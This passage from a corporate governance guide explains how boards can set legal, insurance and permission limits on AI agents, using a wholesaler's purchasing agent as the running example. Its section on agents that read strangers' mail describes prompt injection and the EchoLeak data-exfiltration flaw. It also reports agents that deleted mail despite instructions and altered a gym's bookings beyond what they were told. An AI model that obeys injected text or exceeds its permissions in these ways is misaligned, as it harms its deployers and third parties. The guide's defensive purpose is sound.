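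Under these statutes, a contract isn't invalid just because no human read the message. Ordinary contract law still determines whether the message amounts to an acceptance, and of what terms. The Governance Institute of Australia notes the same limit in Australia's Electronic Transactions Act, which protects automated transactions from being invalid solely because no person took part but doesn't establish that the company intended to make a contract.

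The uniform act's section on errors mainly helps a person who makes a mistake while dealing with a program, for instance by typing 100 instead of 10 on a site that offers no chance to correct it. A company whose own program made the mistake has to rely on the general law.

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL, 2025) has published a *Model Law on Automated Contracting* that deals more directly with AI. The model law is not binding until a state enacts it. Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade* describes a separate model law meant to help Commonwealth countries adopt this and other recent UNCITRAL texts.

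UNCITRAL treats automated systems as tools with no will or legal personality. Article 7 attributes a system's action using any procedure the parties have agreed on. If they haven't agreed on one, it attributes the action to the person who used the system for that purpose. A court might consider who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited from the action. The action can be attributed to a company that didn't know about the particular message, and an unexpected result alone doesn't prevent this.

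Article 8, which states can choose to leave out, gives the company a way to escape an unexpected action. The other party can't rely on the action if two conditions hold:

- The company could not reasonably have expected the action.
- The other party knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the company did not expect it.

Courts have had trouble with similar questions about conventional software. In Quoine v. B2C2, which Singapore's highest court decided in 2020, a fault on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange led programs to trade at about 250 times the market price. Quoine reversed the trades, and B2C2, the trader that had profited, sued. Quoine argued that the trades rested on a mistake that B2C2 had exploited. Since a program can't know anything, the court asked what B2C2's programmer had known when he wrote its software. It concluded that he hadn't been trying to exploit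 anyone's mistake, and ruled against Quoine.

That method works less well for an AI agent, because no programmer decided in advance how it would answer a particular email. UNCITRAL considered a rule on how to establish a party's state of mind in such cases, but left the problem to judges.

### An unapproved price rise

A pan manufacturer asks a wholesaler for an 8% price increase, which their contract rules out. The wholesaler's AI agent replies, "We confirm the new price from Monday." Nobody at the wholesaler approved the reply. If the wholesaler has 5,000 pans on order at $40 each, the email will cost it $16,000.

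The manufacturer can argue that it asked a clear question and got a clear answer from the purchasing department's address. No person had to review the email for it to count. If the agent had been confirming changes for months and the wholesaler had honoured them, the manufacturer had no reason to doubt this one. It may also have relied on the answer, perhaps by buying steel at a higher price.

In most US states, the Uniform Commercial Code allows parties to a sale of goods to change the price during the contract if they act in good faith, and the manufacturer needn't offer anything in return. The code also enforces a clause that requires a signed document for any change. Such a clause is probably the wholesaler's best defence, especially if it names who may sign. But a company can waive the clause by its conduct, and the wholesaler may have done so if it has accepted price changes by email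 all year.

Article 8 of the model law may not help the wholesaler much. During the drafting, participants described unexpected actions as ones that would have led the company to refuse the contract or insist on fundamentally different terms, and an 8% increase may not be large enough. The manufacturer could also reply that it had no reason to suspect an error, because buyers sometimes agree to pay more than they have to to keep a good supplier. If the purchasing department's own reports show two similar acceptances last quarter, the wholesaler can hardly claim that it couldn't have expected a third. It would have a much better case if the agent had agreed to pay $4,000 a pan.

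On these facts, the manufacturer seems to have the stronger claim unless the contract restricts amendments. The wholesaler should object in writing as soon as somebody notices the email, before the manufacturer relies on the new price. If the wholesaler pays the new price for three months and then objects, it will appear to have agreed.

The two companies could also settle the question in advance in a framework agreement. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) contains draft terms for such an agreement. The draft is a joint project of the European Law Institute and UNCITRAL, and the institute has not yet adopted it.

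Under these terms, each company bears the legal effects of what its own system does, but the parties can make an exception for an "unexpected outcome", which they could define as any action outside the purposes listed in the agreement. If the list covers delivery dates and quantities but not prices, the wholesaler could refuse to be bound by the pan email. Under one version, the wholesaler must give prompt notice or remain bound, which seems fair to a manufacturer that is planning production around the answer.

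### What the vendor will pay

The vendor can argue that its product worked as designed and that the wholesaler chose to let it send emails without approval. The wholesaler has a better claim if the product sent emails despite a setting that required approval, or if the vendor promised a control that didn't exist. UNCITRAL's model law leaves such claims to other law. The Governance Institute of Australia considers the deployer primarily liable wherever in the supply chain the fault arose, so the wholesaler may have to pay the manufacturer first and then pursue its claim against the vendor.

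Business software contracts commonly cap the vendor's liability at the fees the customer paid over the previous year and exclude indirect losses such as lost profits. If the wholesaler pays $40,000 a year and a fault in the product causes the agent to send $300,000 to a fraudster, the wholesaler bears at least $260,000 of the loss under such a cap.

Evans and colleagues advise boards to check whether contracts with AI vendors include audit rights, a duty to notify the customer of changes and clear liability provisions. The duty to notify may be the most useful in practice. They warn that a provider may update the model inside an agent without telling its customers, and the agent may then handle the same email differently. With two weeks' notice, the purchasing department could test the new version on the pan email and a few hundred other old messages before using it.

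A bank may be able to negotiate all of these terms, but a wholesaler that buys a standard subscription probably can't. The wholesaler's board should assume the company will bear most losses itself, which is a reason to keep the agent's permissions narrow.

Vendors can also be directly liable to outsiders, though this doesn't relieve the deployer of liability. In Mobley v. Workday, a rejected job applicant claims that Workday's screening software, which many employers use, discriminated against him. A federal judge in California allowed the claim to proceed in 2024 on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, in the legal sense, by taking over part of their hiring. The European Union's new product liability directive, which applies to products sold from December 2026, also covers software, but it compensates only individuals, for injury, property damage and loss of data, so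 a business that has overpaid for goods can't use it.

### What insurance covers

Insurance policies written before AI agents were common often don't mention AI, and whether they pay depends on how the insurer interprets the older wording. Different policies cover different losses, so a director who asks only whether the company has insurance for AI won't get a useful answer.

| Policy | What it usually covers | Difficulty with an agent |
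|---|---|---|
| General liability | Injury, property damage, defamation and similar claims | Newer forms may exclude generative AI; a bad price is a purely financial loss |
| Crime | Theft and some kinds of payment fraud | The policy may require that somebody deceived an employee |
| Cyber | Data breaches and the cost of responding to them | The insurer may dispute a leak by software that had permission to read and send the data |
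| Directors' and officers' liability | Claims against directors, including settlements | Some insurers have exclusions for any use of AI |

Insurers have begun to write exclusions for AI. In January 2026, Verisk, whose standard forms many US insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. The broadest removes cover for injury, property damage, defamation and similar claims that arise from generative AI. Insurers can choose which customers' policies include it, so the wholesaler has to check its own policy for it.

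The insurer W. R. Berkley has gone further. Its exclusion for directors' and officers' policies and some other liability policies removes cover for claims arising from practically any use, deployment or development of AI. Insurers paid the Boeing directors' settlement, but directors whose policy contains Berkley's exclusion might have to pay for their own defence in a suit about an agent, even if they had done nothing wrong.

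Crime insurance has a less obvious gap, because many policies define an employee as a natural person. If a fraudster's email deceives the accounts clerk into changing a manufacturer's bank details, the policy may pay, often up to a lower limit than for other crimes. If the same email deceives the agent, the insurer can argue that no employee was deceived. The wholesaler should ask its broker for a written answer on this case before the renewal date.

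### Who answers inside the company

Suppose the finance chief asks how the agent came to accept the price rise. Everyone involved can give an honest explanation.

| Person or firm | Part in the error | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer | Told the agent to clear the backlog of supplier emails by Friday | "I never mentioned prices." |
| IT specialist | Let the agent send replies without approval | "Purchasing asked for it." |
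| Purchasing manager | Asked for fewer approval requests | "I thought it only confirmed deliveries." |
| Finance chief | Approved the budget | "It was a purchasing tool." |
| Vendor | Replaced the underlying model in March | "The customer controls the settings." |

None of them decided that the agent could accept price rises. The purchasing manager knew that she had to approve every increase herself, and the IT specialist knew what the software could do. Neither asked the other, because human buyers had always known to check with her first.

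*The Authority Resolution Framework* (Shariff, 2026) attributes this kind of failure to differences between the places where a company records authority, such as job roles, written procedures and system permissions. Different teams maintain these records at different times, so they drift apart. Employees used their judgement to make up for the differences, but that judgement is lost when an agent does the work. Shariff, an independent researcher, has not yet tested his proposed method for measuring the drift, but his explanation fits the wholesaler's case, where a rule that existed mainly in people's heads was never added to the agent's settings.

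After such an error, the company may be tempted to blame the person most closely involved. The Governance Institute of Australia mentions the researcher Madeleine Elish's idea of a "moral crumple zone", in which a person takes the blame for an automated system they barely controlled. At the wholesaler, that person would probably be the buyer. Disciplining him would not change the setting that allowed the email.

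The usual remedy is an accountable owner, a named person who answers inside the company for one agent's actions. The Governance Institute recommends either naming such an owner for each agent or dividing the responsibilities among specialists. It makes sense to divide the work, since few people understand both purchasing contracts and cybersecurity, but the specialists should report to one owner. Otherwise nobody answers for the whole agent, and the company is left with the five explanations in the table.

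The wholesaler's purchasing manager should be the agent's owner, because she can tell a good reply to a supplier from a bad one, which the head of IT probably can't. She also needs the right to see and change the agent's settings, veto new permissions, and switch the agent off without asking anybody. If she has only the title, she will be blamed for failures she had no power to prevent.

The finance chief should be the responsible executive, because the agent schedules payments and the purchasing manager may be reluctant to slow down a tool that her department depends on. His job is to make sure that the owner supervises the agent's daily work, to settle disputes between purchasing and IT, and to answer to the board.

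### How financial regulators hold one person responsible

Some financial regulators require firms to assign responsibility in this way. Under the UK's Senior Managers Regime, a bank must give each senior manager a written statement of responsibilities and send it to the regulator. If the bank breaks a rule in a manager's area, the regulator can fine the manager only if it shows that he or she failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the breach.

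TSB, a British bank, shows how this works when a supplier runs the technology. In April 2018, it moved its customers' records to a new system that a sister company had built and was to operate. After the move, many customers couldn't use their accounts. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million. In 2023, one of them, the Prudential Regulation Authority, also fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for not doing enough to make sure the supplier was ready. The case did not involve AI, but the finance chief's and the vendor's excuses in the table raise similar questions about responsibility.

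Australia's Financial Accountability Regime has imposed similar duties on senior people at banks since March 2024 and at insurers and pension funds since March 2025. Its regulators can disqualify a person who fails to meet those duties.

These rules can make managers cautious, and some may refuse to take responsibility for software that nobody can fully predict. The test of reasonable steps partly addresses this concern, because a manager who tested the agent, limited its permissions and acted on early errors has a defence even if the agent later makes an expensive mistake.

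The wholesaler isn't a financial firm, so no regulator will ask for such a statement, but its board can. A single page could name the purchasing manager as the agent's owner, a deputy to cover her holidays, and the finance chief as the responsible executive. It could also list the settings that neither IT nor the vendor may change without the owner's agreement. The purchasing manager and the finance chief should both sign it before the agent sends its first email.

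## Written limits on what an agent may read, send and do

An accountable owner needs a standard to hold the agent to, and that standard starts with the board's risk appetite, meaning the kinds and amount of risk the directors will accept. Directors express their risk appetite in words, which somebody has to turn into settings that a computer system can apply, such as which fields an account may edit.

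If the wholesaler's board decides that no software may choose where the company's money goes, management first has to find every agent that can reach suppliers' bank details and classify each one by what it could do. The purchasing agent's delegation of authority, the document that sets out what the agent may commit the company to, then has to prohibit changing bank details or adding payees. The IT department removes the agent's permission to edit those fields, logs in as the agent and tries to change an account number. If the purchasing system rejects the change, it is enforcing the board's decision. IT repeats the test whenever the model, the tools or the agent's work changes.

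Many companies write down limits on what an agent may do but never build them into their prompts, tools and running agents. *The Enterprise AI Governance Layer as a Control Plane* (Sure, 2026) calls this "policy drift".

### Finding the agents

A company can't limit an agent it doesn't know about. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security managers, recommends an inventory that records each agent's accountable owner, its business purpose, the systems and data it can reach, and the actions it can take. The inventory should include agents still in pilot, because one connected to a live mailbox can send real emails.

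The Governance Institute of Australia suggests that boards also ask about agents built into purchased software and agents that employees set up on their own. At the wholesaler, the accounting software might add an assistant that chases customers for late payments, and a clerk could switch it on from a menu without IT's approval. A sales manager might connect her own AI subscription to her work mailbox, also without approval, so that it can answer enquiries while she travels.

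A company won't find all its AI agents through a registration form. In *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime*, Oswal and Cadeddu (2026) argue that a company has to discover its agents, because anyone who can connect a program to an AI model can create one. If people must register an agent before it can run, they may skip the step or run the agent outside the company's controls. Oswal and Cadeddu work for Aurite AI, which develops such controls, and they report no evaluation of its system. But it's hard to dispute that the employees who fill in a form will mostly be those who follow the rules.

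They suggest checking several sources against each other for discrepancies. The wholesaler could compare IT's register with the list of outside apps with access to company mailboxes, the expense claims for AI subscriptions, and its software vendors' written answers about which features act without a person. The sales manager's assistant would appear among the connected apps and probably in her expenses, but not in the register.

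Larger companies can buy software for this. Sure lists Microsoft's Agent 365 and Google's Agent Registry among the products, but describes current offerings as vendor-specific and fragmented. A company with agents from several vendors will therefore still have to combine the lists.

Every agent in the inventory should have its own account. Oswal and Cadeddu point out that if an agent uses an employee's login, no one can tell from the logs which of them took an action. The company also can't restrict the agent without restricting the employee.

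### Classifying them

Evans and colleagues suggest describing every agent along the same five dimensions so that a board can compare agents. The table describes two of the wholesaler's agents this way.

| Dimension | What it describes | Purchasing agent | Late-payment assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function | How far the work goes beyond a single well-defined task | Several tasks, some of which need judgement | Sends reminders |
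| Predictability | How consistent and explainable the agent's behaviour is | The same email may lead to different steps | Uses the same wording each time |
| Operating environment | How controlled and complex the agent's surroundings are | Anybody can write to the mailbox | Writes to customers but doesn't read their replies |
| Scope | Which systems and data the agent can reach | Mail, contracts, orders and payments | Unpaid invoices and customers' addresses |
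| Autonomy | How independently the agent acts | Sends and schedules within limits | Sends on a timetable |

The purchasing agent is much riskier than the other agent, because strangers can influence it and it has access to the payment system. A company that classified agents by autonomy alone would treat them alike, since both send email without asking. Averaging the five dimensions into a score would be a mistake, because reliable behaviour on most days doesn't make up for the risk of access to the payment system.

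A director also can't judge from the dimensions how bad an error could be. OpenAI proposes describing this with the "maximum completed effect", the most consequential thing an agent can do before an independent person or system has to make another decision. At worst, the late-payment assistant could offend a good customer. The purchasing agent could send a confidential price list to a competitor or pay a false invoice. A board can discuss a one-sentence description of this effect for each agent without knowing anything about the software.

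Some uses may look too risky after this exercise. In May 2026, six cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published joint guidance on agents (CISA, 2026). The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), which led Australia's part in it, summarises the advice as introducing agents gradually and using them only for low-risk tasks. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the agencies also warn companies never to give an agent "broad or unrestricted access", especially to sensitive data or critical systems.

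The late-payment assistant would probably meet that standard, but the purchasing agent probably wouldn't, because it reads confidential contracts and schedules payments. The agencies wrote for governments and operators of critical infrastructure as well as ordinary businesses, and a wholesaler can reasonably accept more risk than a power company. The wholesaler's directors should still know that they are departing from the official advice, and record why.

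### The delegation of authority

Many companies already have a delegation of authority for their employees, which might let a buyer place orders of up to $5,000 and a department head sign contracts of up to $50,000. The Governance Institute of Australia recommends that boards and executives approve a similar statement for each agent, covering:

- the types of decision the agent may make
- financial and operational thresholds
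- the events that must make it stop and refer the matter to a person
- the areas reserved for human review.

The institute argues that a company without such a statement can't show that an action was within the agent's authority.

SEEK, which runs about 50 AI services and sponsored the white paper, claims in its case study for the institute that deploying an agent is "an act of delegation, not a technology adoption". A company that sees its agent as a tool will test it, track its versions and manage its access. One that sees it as a delegate will also limit its authority, decide who supervises it and say when it must refer a matter upwards. The agent should not have sent the email accepting the price of the pans, even if the email was polite, accurate and free of technical faults.

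SEEK is right that a company should give an agent a written delegation like an employee's, but the comparison is weaker for enforcement. An employee reads her delegation, asks when she is unsure and may lose her job if she ignores it. The threat of dismissal doesn't work on an agent, so the company has to enforce the delegation through access controls, as it would for a tool.

SEEK argues for giving an agent only the data access a defined task requires and revoking it as soon as the task is done. It also runs an internal platform on which any employee can build an agent. The agent can see only what its builder is already authorised to see, and employees start with minimal permissions and get more by passing an assessment. The cap on access gives little protection when the builder is a finance chief who can see almost everything, so the minimal starting permissions matter more.

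A delegation has to describe the agent's task as well as its budget. OpenAI gives the example of an invoice agent that notices a subscription to document-signing software is about to lapse and tries to renew it. The vendor and the amount may both be within the agent's limits, but nobody gave it the job of renewing contracts.

The board needn't write all this itself. Evans and colleagues suggest that it agree on "bright lines", the things an agent must never do independently, such as making decisions with significant legal consequences or irreversible transactions above a set value. The wholesaler's board could fix the prohibited actions and let the purchasing manager draft the rest. The result might look like this:

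*Delegation of authority for the purchasing agent. Purpose: to keep open orders consistent with what existing suppliers report, and to schedule payment of their invoices. Owner: purchasing manager. Responsible executive: finance chief.*

| | Permitted | Conditional: a person approves first | Prohibited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | The purchasing mailbox; the orders and contract of the supplier concerned | Closed orders, for a named query | Other mailboxes; payroll; customers' records |
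| Send | Acknowledgements, questions and delivery dates, in set wording, to registered suppliers | Any other message, including anything about prices, quantities or contract terms | One supplier's prices or terms to another outside party |
| Act | Change delivery dates; schedule payments of up to $10,000 that match an order and a delivery record | Change prices or quantities; schedule larger payments | Change bank details; add payees; sign, renew or cancel contracts; delete mail or records; change its own settings |

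*Stop and refer to the owner if a message mentions new bank details or legal action, or if an invoice doesn't match its order. This delegation expires after six months, or earlier if the model, tools or scope changes.*

The $10,000 is an example, since the right threshold depends on what errors cost and how many of them a reviewer would catch. But even with the wrong figure, the IT specialist would have learned from this half-page that the agent mustn't accept the price of the pans on its own.

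### Why an instruction isn't a limit

Pasting the delegation into the agent's prompt, the text that tells the model what to do, is the quickest way to apply it and is worth doing. But Kaptein and colleagues explain that a prompt can't enforce anything. The model may misread the instruction, or a stranger's email may override it, and nothing then stops the agent from sending a forbidden message. An agent called OpenClaw, for example, deleted mail from a security researcher's inbox even though she had told it to ask first. OpenAI, which sells agents, also calls instructions alone "a weak defense".

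A withheld permission doesn't depend on the model at all, because the payment system itself refuses the request.

Permissions can also prevent actions that nobody thought to forbid. In August 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate described a case, first reported by ABC News, in which a user's AI assistant changed a gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list, which the user hadn't explicitly approved and the agent couldn't undo. An instruction would have prevented this only if the user had thought of it beforehand, but an account that could edit only the user's own bookings would have prevented it anyway.

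Many permissions are too coarse to match a delegation. Oswal and Cadeddu note that a rule letting an agent reach the payment system doesn't determine which payments it may make. Useful limits specify whom the agent may pay and how much. OpenAI recommends placing each control as close as possible to the effect it limits, so the payment system should apply the $10,000 threshold. The wholesaler could enforce its delegation as follows.

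| Rule | Setting | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Never add payees or change bank details | The agent's account can't edit those fields | An employee makes the change because of a misleading message from the agent |
| Pay no more than $10,000 without approval | The payment system caps each payment from the agent's account | The agent splits a large invoice, unless there is also a daily cap |
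| Send only set wording to registered suppliers | The mail system blocks other addresses and turns any other text into a draft | The agent puts a wrong date into the set wording |
| Never send one supplier's terms to another | Each session can open only one supplier's records | Somebody has filed a price list under the wrong supplier |

The last rule is the hardest to enforce because each step in such a leak is permitted, and ordinary access control checks each step separately. Kaptein and colleagues propose separate software that would examine the whole sequence before allowing the next step. The wholesaler can get much of the benefit more simply by starting a new session for each supplier, with access only to that supplier's orders and contract, so that the agent has no other supplier's prices to disclose.

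Security specialists use the term least privilege, or least access, for giving an account only the access its task requires. Evans and colleagues add that permissions should expire, and warn that an agent authorised to book travel may also be technically able to approve expenses if nobody defines its limits. Some products offer only all-or-nothing access, for example to an entire mailbox. In that case, the wholesaler could forward the relevant mail to a separate mailbox for the agent. If that isn't possible, it should look for another product.

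### Agents that read strangers' mail

Permissions matter most when someone tries to misuse the agent. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) gives email-monitoring agents as an example of software exposed to prompt injection, because an attacker only needs to send them a message.

How much damage an attacker can do depends on what the agent can access. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) identified a dangerous combination of three things: private data, content from people the company has no reason to trust, and a way to communicate with the outside. An agent without private data has nothing to leak, one that never reads strangers' text can't be attacked through its mail, and one that can't send information out can't pass anything back to the attacker.

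Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this into a design rule. Until developers can reliably detect prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of the three properties in a session, and an agent that needs all three should operate only under supervision. Meta widens the last property to include changing anything in a system. This broader version suits the wholesaler, because a false payment can hurt it as much as a leak.

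The purchasing agent has all three properties, and the wholesaler has several ways of giving one up:

- **Outside mail.** The agent could read mail only from registered suppliers. This would exclude most strangers, but not a criminal who has taken over a supplier's account.
- **Private data.** The agent could sort mail without access to contracts, orders or old correspondence. It would be much safer, but couldn't check whether a delivery date fits the order.
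- **Sending and acting.** The agent could prepare drafts and proposed changes for a buyer to approve. It would keep most of its usefulness, but the buyers would have more to read.

The delegation lets the agent read only one supplier's records and limits unsupervised messages to set wording and known addresses. An attacker could still try to make the agent schedule a payment, but the payment would have to match a real order and delivery and go to an account already on file. These limits reduce the exposure but don't fully satisfy Meta's rule, because the agent can still schedule a payment after reading outside mail. To follow the rule strictly, the board would need to have a person approve the payments too.

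Meta stresses that its rule doesn't protect against ordinary mistakes or excessive permissions, and that a design that follows the rule can still fail if a user approves a warning without reading it.

Researchers at Aim Security found a flaw, which they named EchoLeak, in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to employees' mail and files. An attacker could have stolen company data by sending an email, without the recipient doing anything, as Cybersecurity Dive reported in June 2025. Microsoft classified the flaw as critical and repaired it on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install, according to SecurityWeek. The Decoder's *Microsoft struggled with critical Copilot vulnerability for months* reports that the full repair took about five months from Aim's first report, and that Microsoft said no customers were affected. The public vulnerability record kept by GCVE (2025)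 also lists no exploitation.

For those five months, customers depended on Microsoft to repair the flaw, and they didn't know about it until it was disclosed. Limiting which files Copilot could read would have reduced what an attacker could obtain. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Willison, 2025) traces the flaw to the same three conditions, and repairing one product doesn't remove them from others. Data could also leave without Copilot sending an email, so if management reports that an agent can't send mail, directors should ask whether it has any other way of passing information outside.

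### When to review the limits

The Governance Institute of Australia recommends starting with pilots that restrict an agent's scope and autonomy, and widening both only as the agent proves reliable. For the first month, the wholesaler's agent might only read mail and write drafts. It could then send messages in set wording, and finally schedule payments.

The vendor may later change the agent even if the company does not. Evans and colleagues want management to reassess an agent when any of the five dimensions changes materially, especially its autonomy, scope or operating environment. OpenAI warns that an update may let a read-only connection change records. It recommends keeping such new actions switched off until the responsible person has reviewed them.

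It also recommends testing new abilities in combination with the old ones. If the vendor adds web search to the purchasing agent, the agent is exposed to text from unknown websites and may gain another way to pass information out. The separation between suppliers and the limits on email then protect the company less well, even though web search looks harmless on its own.

A full review after every update would take so long that people would stop doing it, but the Governance Institute acknowledges that it is hard to allow some flexibility without letting in new risks. The wholesaler could match the effort to the change. For a new model, the test on old emails would be enough, provided IT also retries the prohibited actions. A new tool would need a fresh classification and an amended delegation. If the agent were also to handle the customer returns mailbox, the company should treat it as a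 new agent. The six-month expiry date is a good time to look for gradual changes that triggered none of these reviews and to remove permissions the agent hasn't used.

### Do tight limits defeat the purpose?

A buyer might complain that an agent limited to set wording, which must ask about every price, is hardly better than a mail filter. If the approved agent is frustrating, employees may also connect other tools to their mailboxes, which would leave the company with less control than before. OpenAI warns of this, and it benefits when customers let agents do more. But Oswal and Cadeddu, who develop controls, give a similar warning about cumbersome registration.

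SEEK reports that the risk from unapproved AI "appears contained" because its internal platform is easier to access and more capable than outside tools. This is the company's early impression of its own programme, and it gives no figures, but it makes sense that people would rarely look for a worse tool than the one they have.

The complaint also applies much more to some limits than to others. The prohibitions barely hinder the wholesaler, because an agent that updates orders has no need to add payees or sign contracts. Most of the agent's work is reading, which needs no approval within the purchasing mailbox and the relevant supplier's records. Most of the lost time comes from actions allowed only under certain conditions, and the company can relax those conditions as it learns how the agent performs.

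A board needs to know what its limits have blocked. The system that Oswal and Cadeddu describe refuses any action nobody has defined and records what kind of action it was, so that a person can decide whether to allow it in future. Suppose a wholesaler's list for one month shows 60 refused changes to order quantities, nearly all of them rounding up to a full carton. The purchasing manager could safely permit those below a small value. If the list also shows two attempts to change bank details, she should find out which emails prompted them and keep the prohibition in place.

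A ban on unapproved tools should come with an alternative for the employees who use them. IT can block unknown apps from connecting to company mailboxes, but the sales manager connected her AI assistant because customers were waiting for answers. The wholesaler could let employees report such tools without being punished and promise a decision on each within a week. The sales manager's assistant might become an approved agent that drafts replies for a colleague to send.

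The objection is sometimes correct. Meta concedes that its rule is a poor fit for background processes in which human approval would be disruptive or ineffective. If the wholesaler wants an agent to answer any stranger's questions overnight, with full access to its contracts and nobody on duty, no setting will make that both useful and safe. The board would have to knowingly accept the risk or tell the purchasing department that suppliers who write overnight will get a reply in the morning.

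## Which actions must wait for a person's approval

The purchasing agent's delegation lists actions it may take, actions it may never take, and actions it may prepare but a person must approve, such as a price change or a large payment. An approval threshold sets which actions must wait, based on their value or type. If the wholesaler sets the threshold too high, expensive errors go out without review. But a threshold that is too low sends its buyers hundreds of requests a week, and they may stop reading them and approve errors under their own names.

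Singapore's government has published advice on which actions should wait for a person's approval, in the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from its Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). IMDA released the framework in January and expanded it in May (version 1.5) after more than 60 companies had commented. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the launch statement from the country's digital ministry (MDDI), describes the framework as guidance, so companies are free to depart from it.

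### Six tests for an action

IMDA recommends approval for high-stakes actions, irreversible actions and unusual behaviour. Its examples of irreversible actions are permanently deleting data, making payments and sending communications. Requiring approval for every communication would hold back all 400 emails that the wholesaler's agent sends in a week, including those that only thank a manufacturer for a delivery note. IMDA also says that continuous human oversight of everything agents do is impractical at scale, so a company has to decide which emails and payments need approval, and six questions can help it do so.

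| Test | Question | Can go ahead | Should wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value | How much could the company lose? | A $200 invoice for spare lids | A $12,000 invoice for ovens |
| Reversibility | Can somebody undo it before it does harm? | A new delivery date in the company's own records | A payment to an account abroad |
| Legal effect | Does it create, change or give up a right? | "We have received your message" | Accepting a price increase |
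| Outside recipients | Does it leave the company? | A note to a buyer | A freely worded reply to a manufacturer |
| Sensitive data | Does it reveal or change confidential information? | Quoting a supplier's own order number | Attaching a contract |
| Novelty | Has the agent done this before, for this supplier and about this amount? | A monthly invoice for the usual sum | An invoice for three times the usual sum |

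Dollar value is the easiest test to automate because payment systems already compare numbers, but it misses commitments that don't state an amount. The email that accepted the 8% price rise on pans contained no dollar figure, yet it could cost the wholesaler $16,000. Any message in which an agent accepts, promises or waives something should therefore wait for approval, whatever the sum.

How easily a mistake can be reversed depends on how soon somebody notices it. Anyone in the purchasing department can correct a wrong delivery date until the warehouse has booked staff to unload the lorry, and after that the correction costs money.

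IMDA gives the example of an agent that behaves unusually by picking a delivery route twice as long as the median. The wholesaler could similarly compare each invoice with the same supplier's last twelve, which needs no AI. This would catch a sudden jump but not a gradual rise. If a supplier's invoices grow by 5% a month, each one looks normal beside the previous one, but after a year they are about 80% higher.

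An outside recipient is rarely enough reason to require approval, since every external email would then have to wait. But it makes the answers to the other questions matter more, because a mistaken email that would only be embarrassing if sent to a colleague may create a contract if sent to a manufacturer.

In one of IMDA's case studies, Dayos, a Singapore-based automation company, sorted its agent's work this way when it replaced its own IT help-desk system with an agent. Before switching the agent on, the company scored every type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether somebody could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. The employee who made the request confirms the result, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, such as repairing a failed connection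 between two systems, the agent writes up the problem and a proposed fix, and an engineer must approve it. The agent doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which includes security changes.

Dayos says it saves $121,000 a year in licence fees, but the case study gives no error rates. The first group of actions also seems too broad, because it includes requests for access on the grounds that every action in the group is reversible. The company can withdraw access, but an employee who has already read a confidential file will still know its contents.

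Asking whether a person can realistically review the action is a useful addition to the six tests. Someone at the wholesaler would have to read all 1,500 incoming emails to approve how they were sorted, so the company has to rely on narrow permissions and later checks for that work.

### What the board sets and what management sets

IMDA makes "key decision makers" responsible for setting goals, permitted uses and escalation procedures, a group that includes board members, executives and department heads. Each company therefore has to decide how to divide this work between its board and its managers. The wholesaler could divide it like this.

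| Board | Management |
|---|---|
| Classes of action that always wait, such as any change to a contract | Which messages and record changes belong to each class |
| A ceiling of $10,000, above which no payment goes out unreviewed | The working threshold, at or below the ceiling |
| The most the agent may pay out unreviewed in a week | Limits for each day and each supplier |
| Prohibited actions | The settings that block them |

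The purchasing manager can lower the working threshold when the agent makes mistakes and raise it again when it improves, but she can't raise it above the $10,000 in the delegation without asking the board. She is the person most bothered by approval requests, and she had asked for fewer of them before the agent accepted the price rise. The board shouldn't set the working threshold itself, because the right figure depends on measurements that may change between meetings.

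### How an agent waits

*A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) describes a customer service email agent that stops after drafting a message. The surrounding software then determines who must approve the draft and through which channel, sends the request and waits for an answer. The example is an illustration rather than a test of a working product.

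In their activity log, a language model decides when to ask for approval. That may be reasonable when the condition for asking is hard to define, but the model can get it wrong. In *Agent-Native Applications*, Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026) define a human checkpoint as a point where execution pauses for permission or other input. They want the runtime software to enforce such limits instead of relying on the agent to restrain itself. The wholesaler's mail system already does this by turning any message that departs from the set wording into a draft.

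The log also shows the approval request going to the person who started the task. At the wholesaler, this would be the buyer who wanted the backlog cleared by Friday. A different buyer should approve the agent's drafts, for the same reason that companies don't usually let employees approve their own expenses.

If nobody answers a request for approval, the action shouldn't happen. IMDA recommends refusing by default when the reviewer is unreachable or when the agent tries something the company has no approval policy for. A manufacturer that wants an answer by Friday can still get an acknowledgement in standard wording.

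### When a review is worth its cost

A review saves money only when it stops an error. Without a review, the average loss on an action is the error rate multiplied by what an error costs. A reviewer prevents part of that loss, and the size of that part is the catch rate, the share of faulty actions that the reviewer detects and stops. A review therefore pays when

*catch rate × error rate × loss from an error > cost of the review.*

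If the wholesaler's agent gets one payment in 200 wrong and a reviewer catches 60% of the errors, reviewing 1,000 payments would stop three of the five errors. Each check takes five minutes of a buyer's time, which costs $4 at $48 an hour, so the 1,000 checks would cost $4,000, or about $1,330 per error stopped. The review is worth it if a typical error costs more than that. If the reviewer catches only 30% of the errors, the threshold doubles to about $2,670.

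The loss from a wrong payment is often smaller than the payment, because an honest manufacturer will return a duplicate, though a fraudster will keep the money. If the wholesaler recovers on average half of what it pays wrongly, the threshold of $1,330 in losses corresponds to payments of about $2,670.

Reviewers also delay some correct payments. If they wrongly stop 2% of these and each delay costs $25 in phone calls and late fees, the average review costs $4.50 instead of $4, and the threshold rises to about $1,500. This is a small change, but a delay could cost much more if it leads the supplier to stop a delivery.

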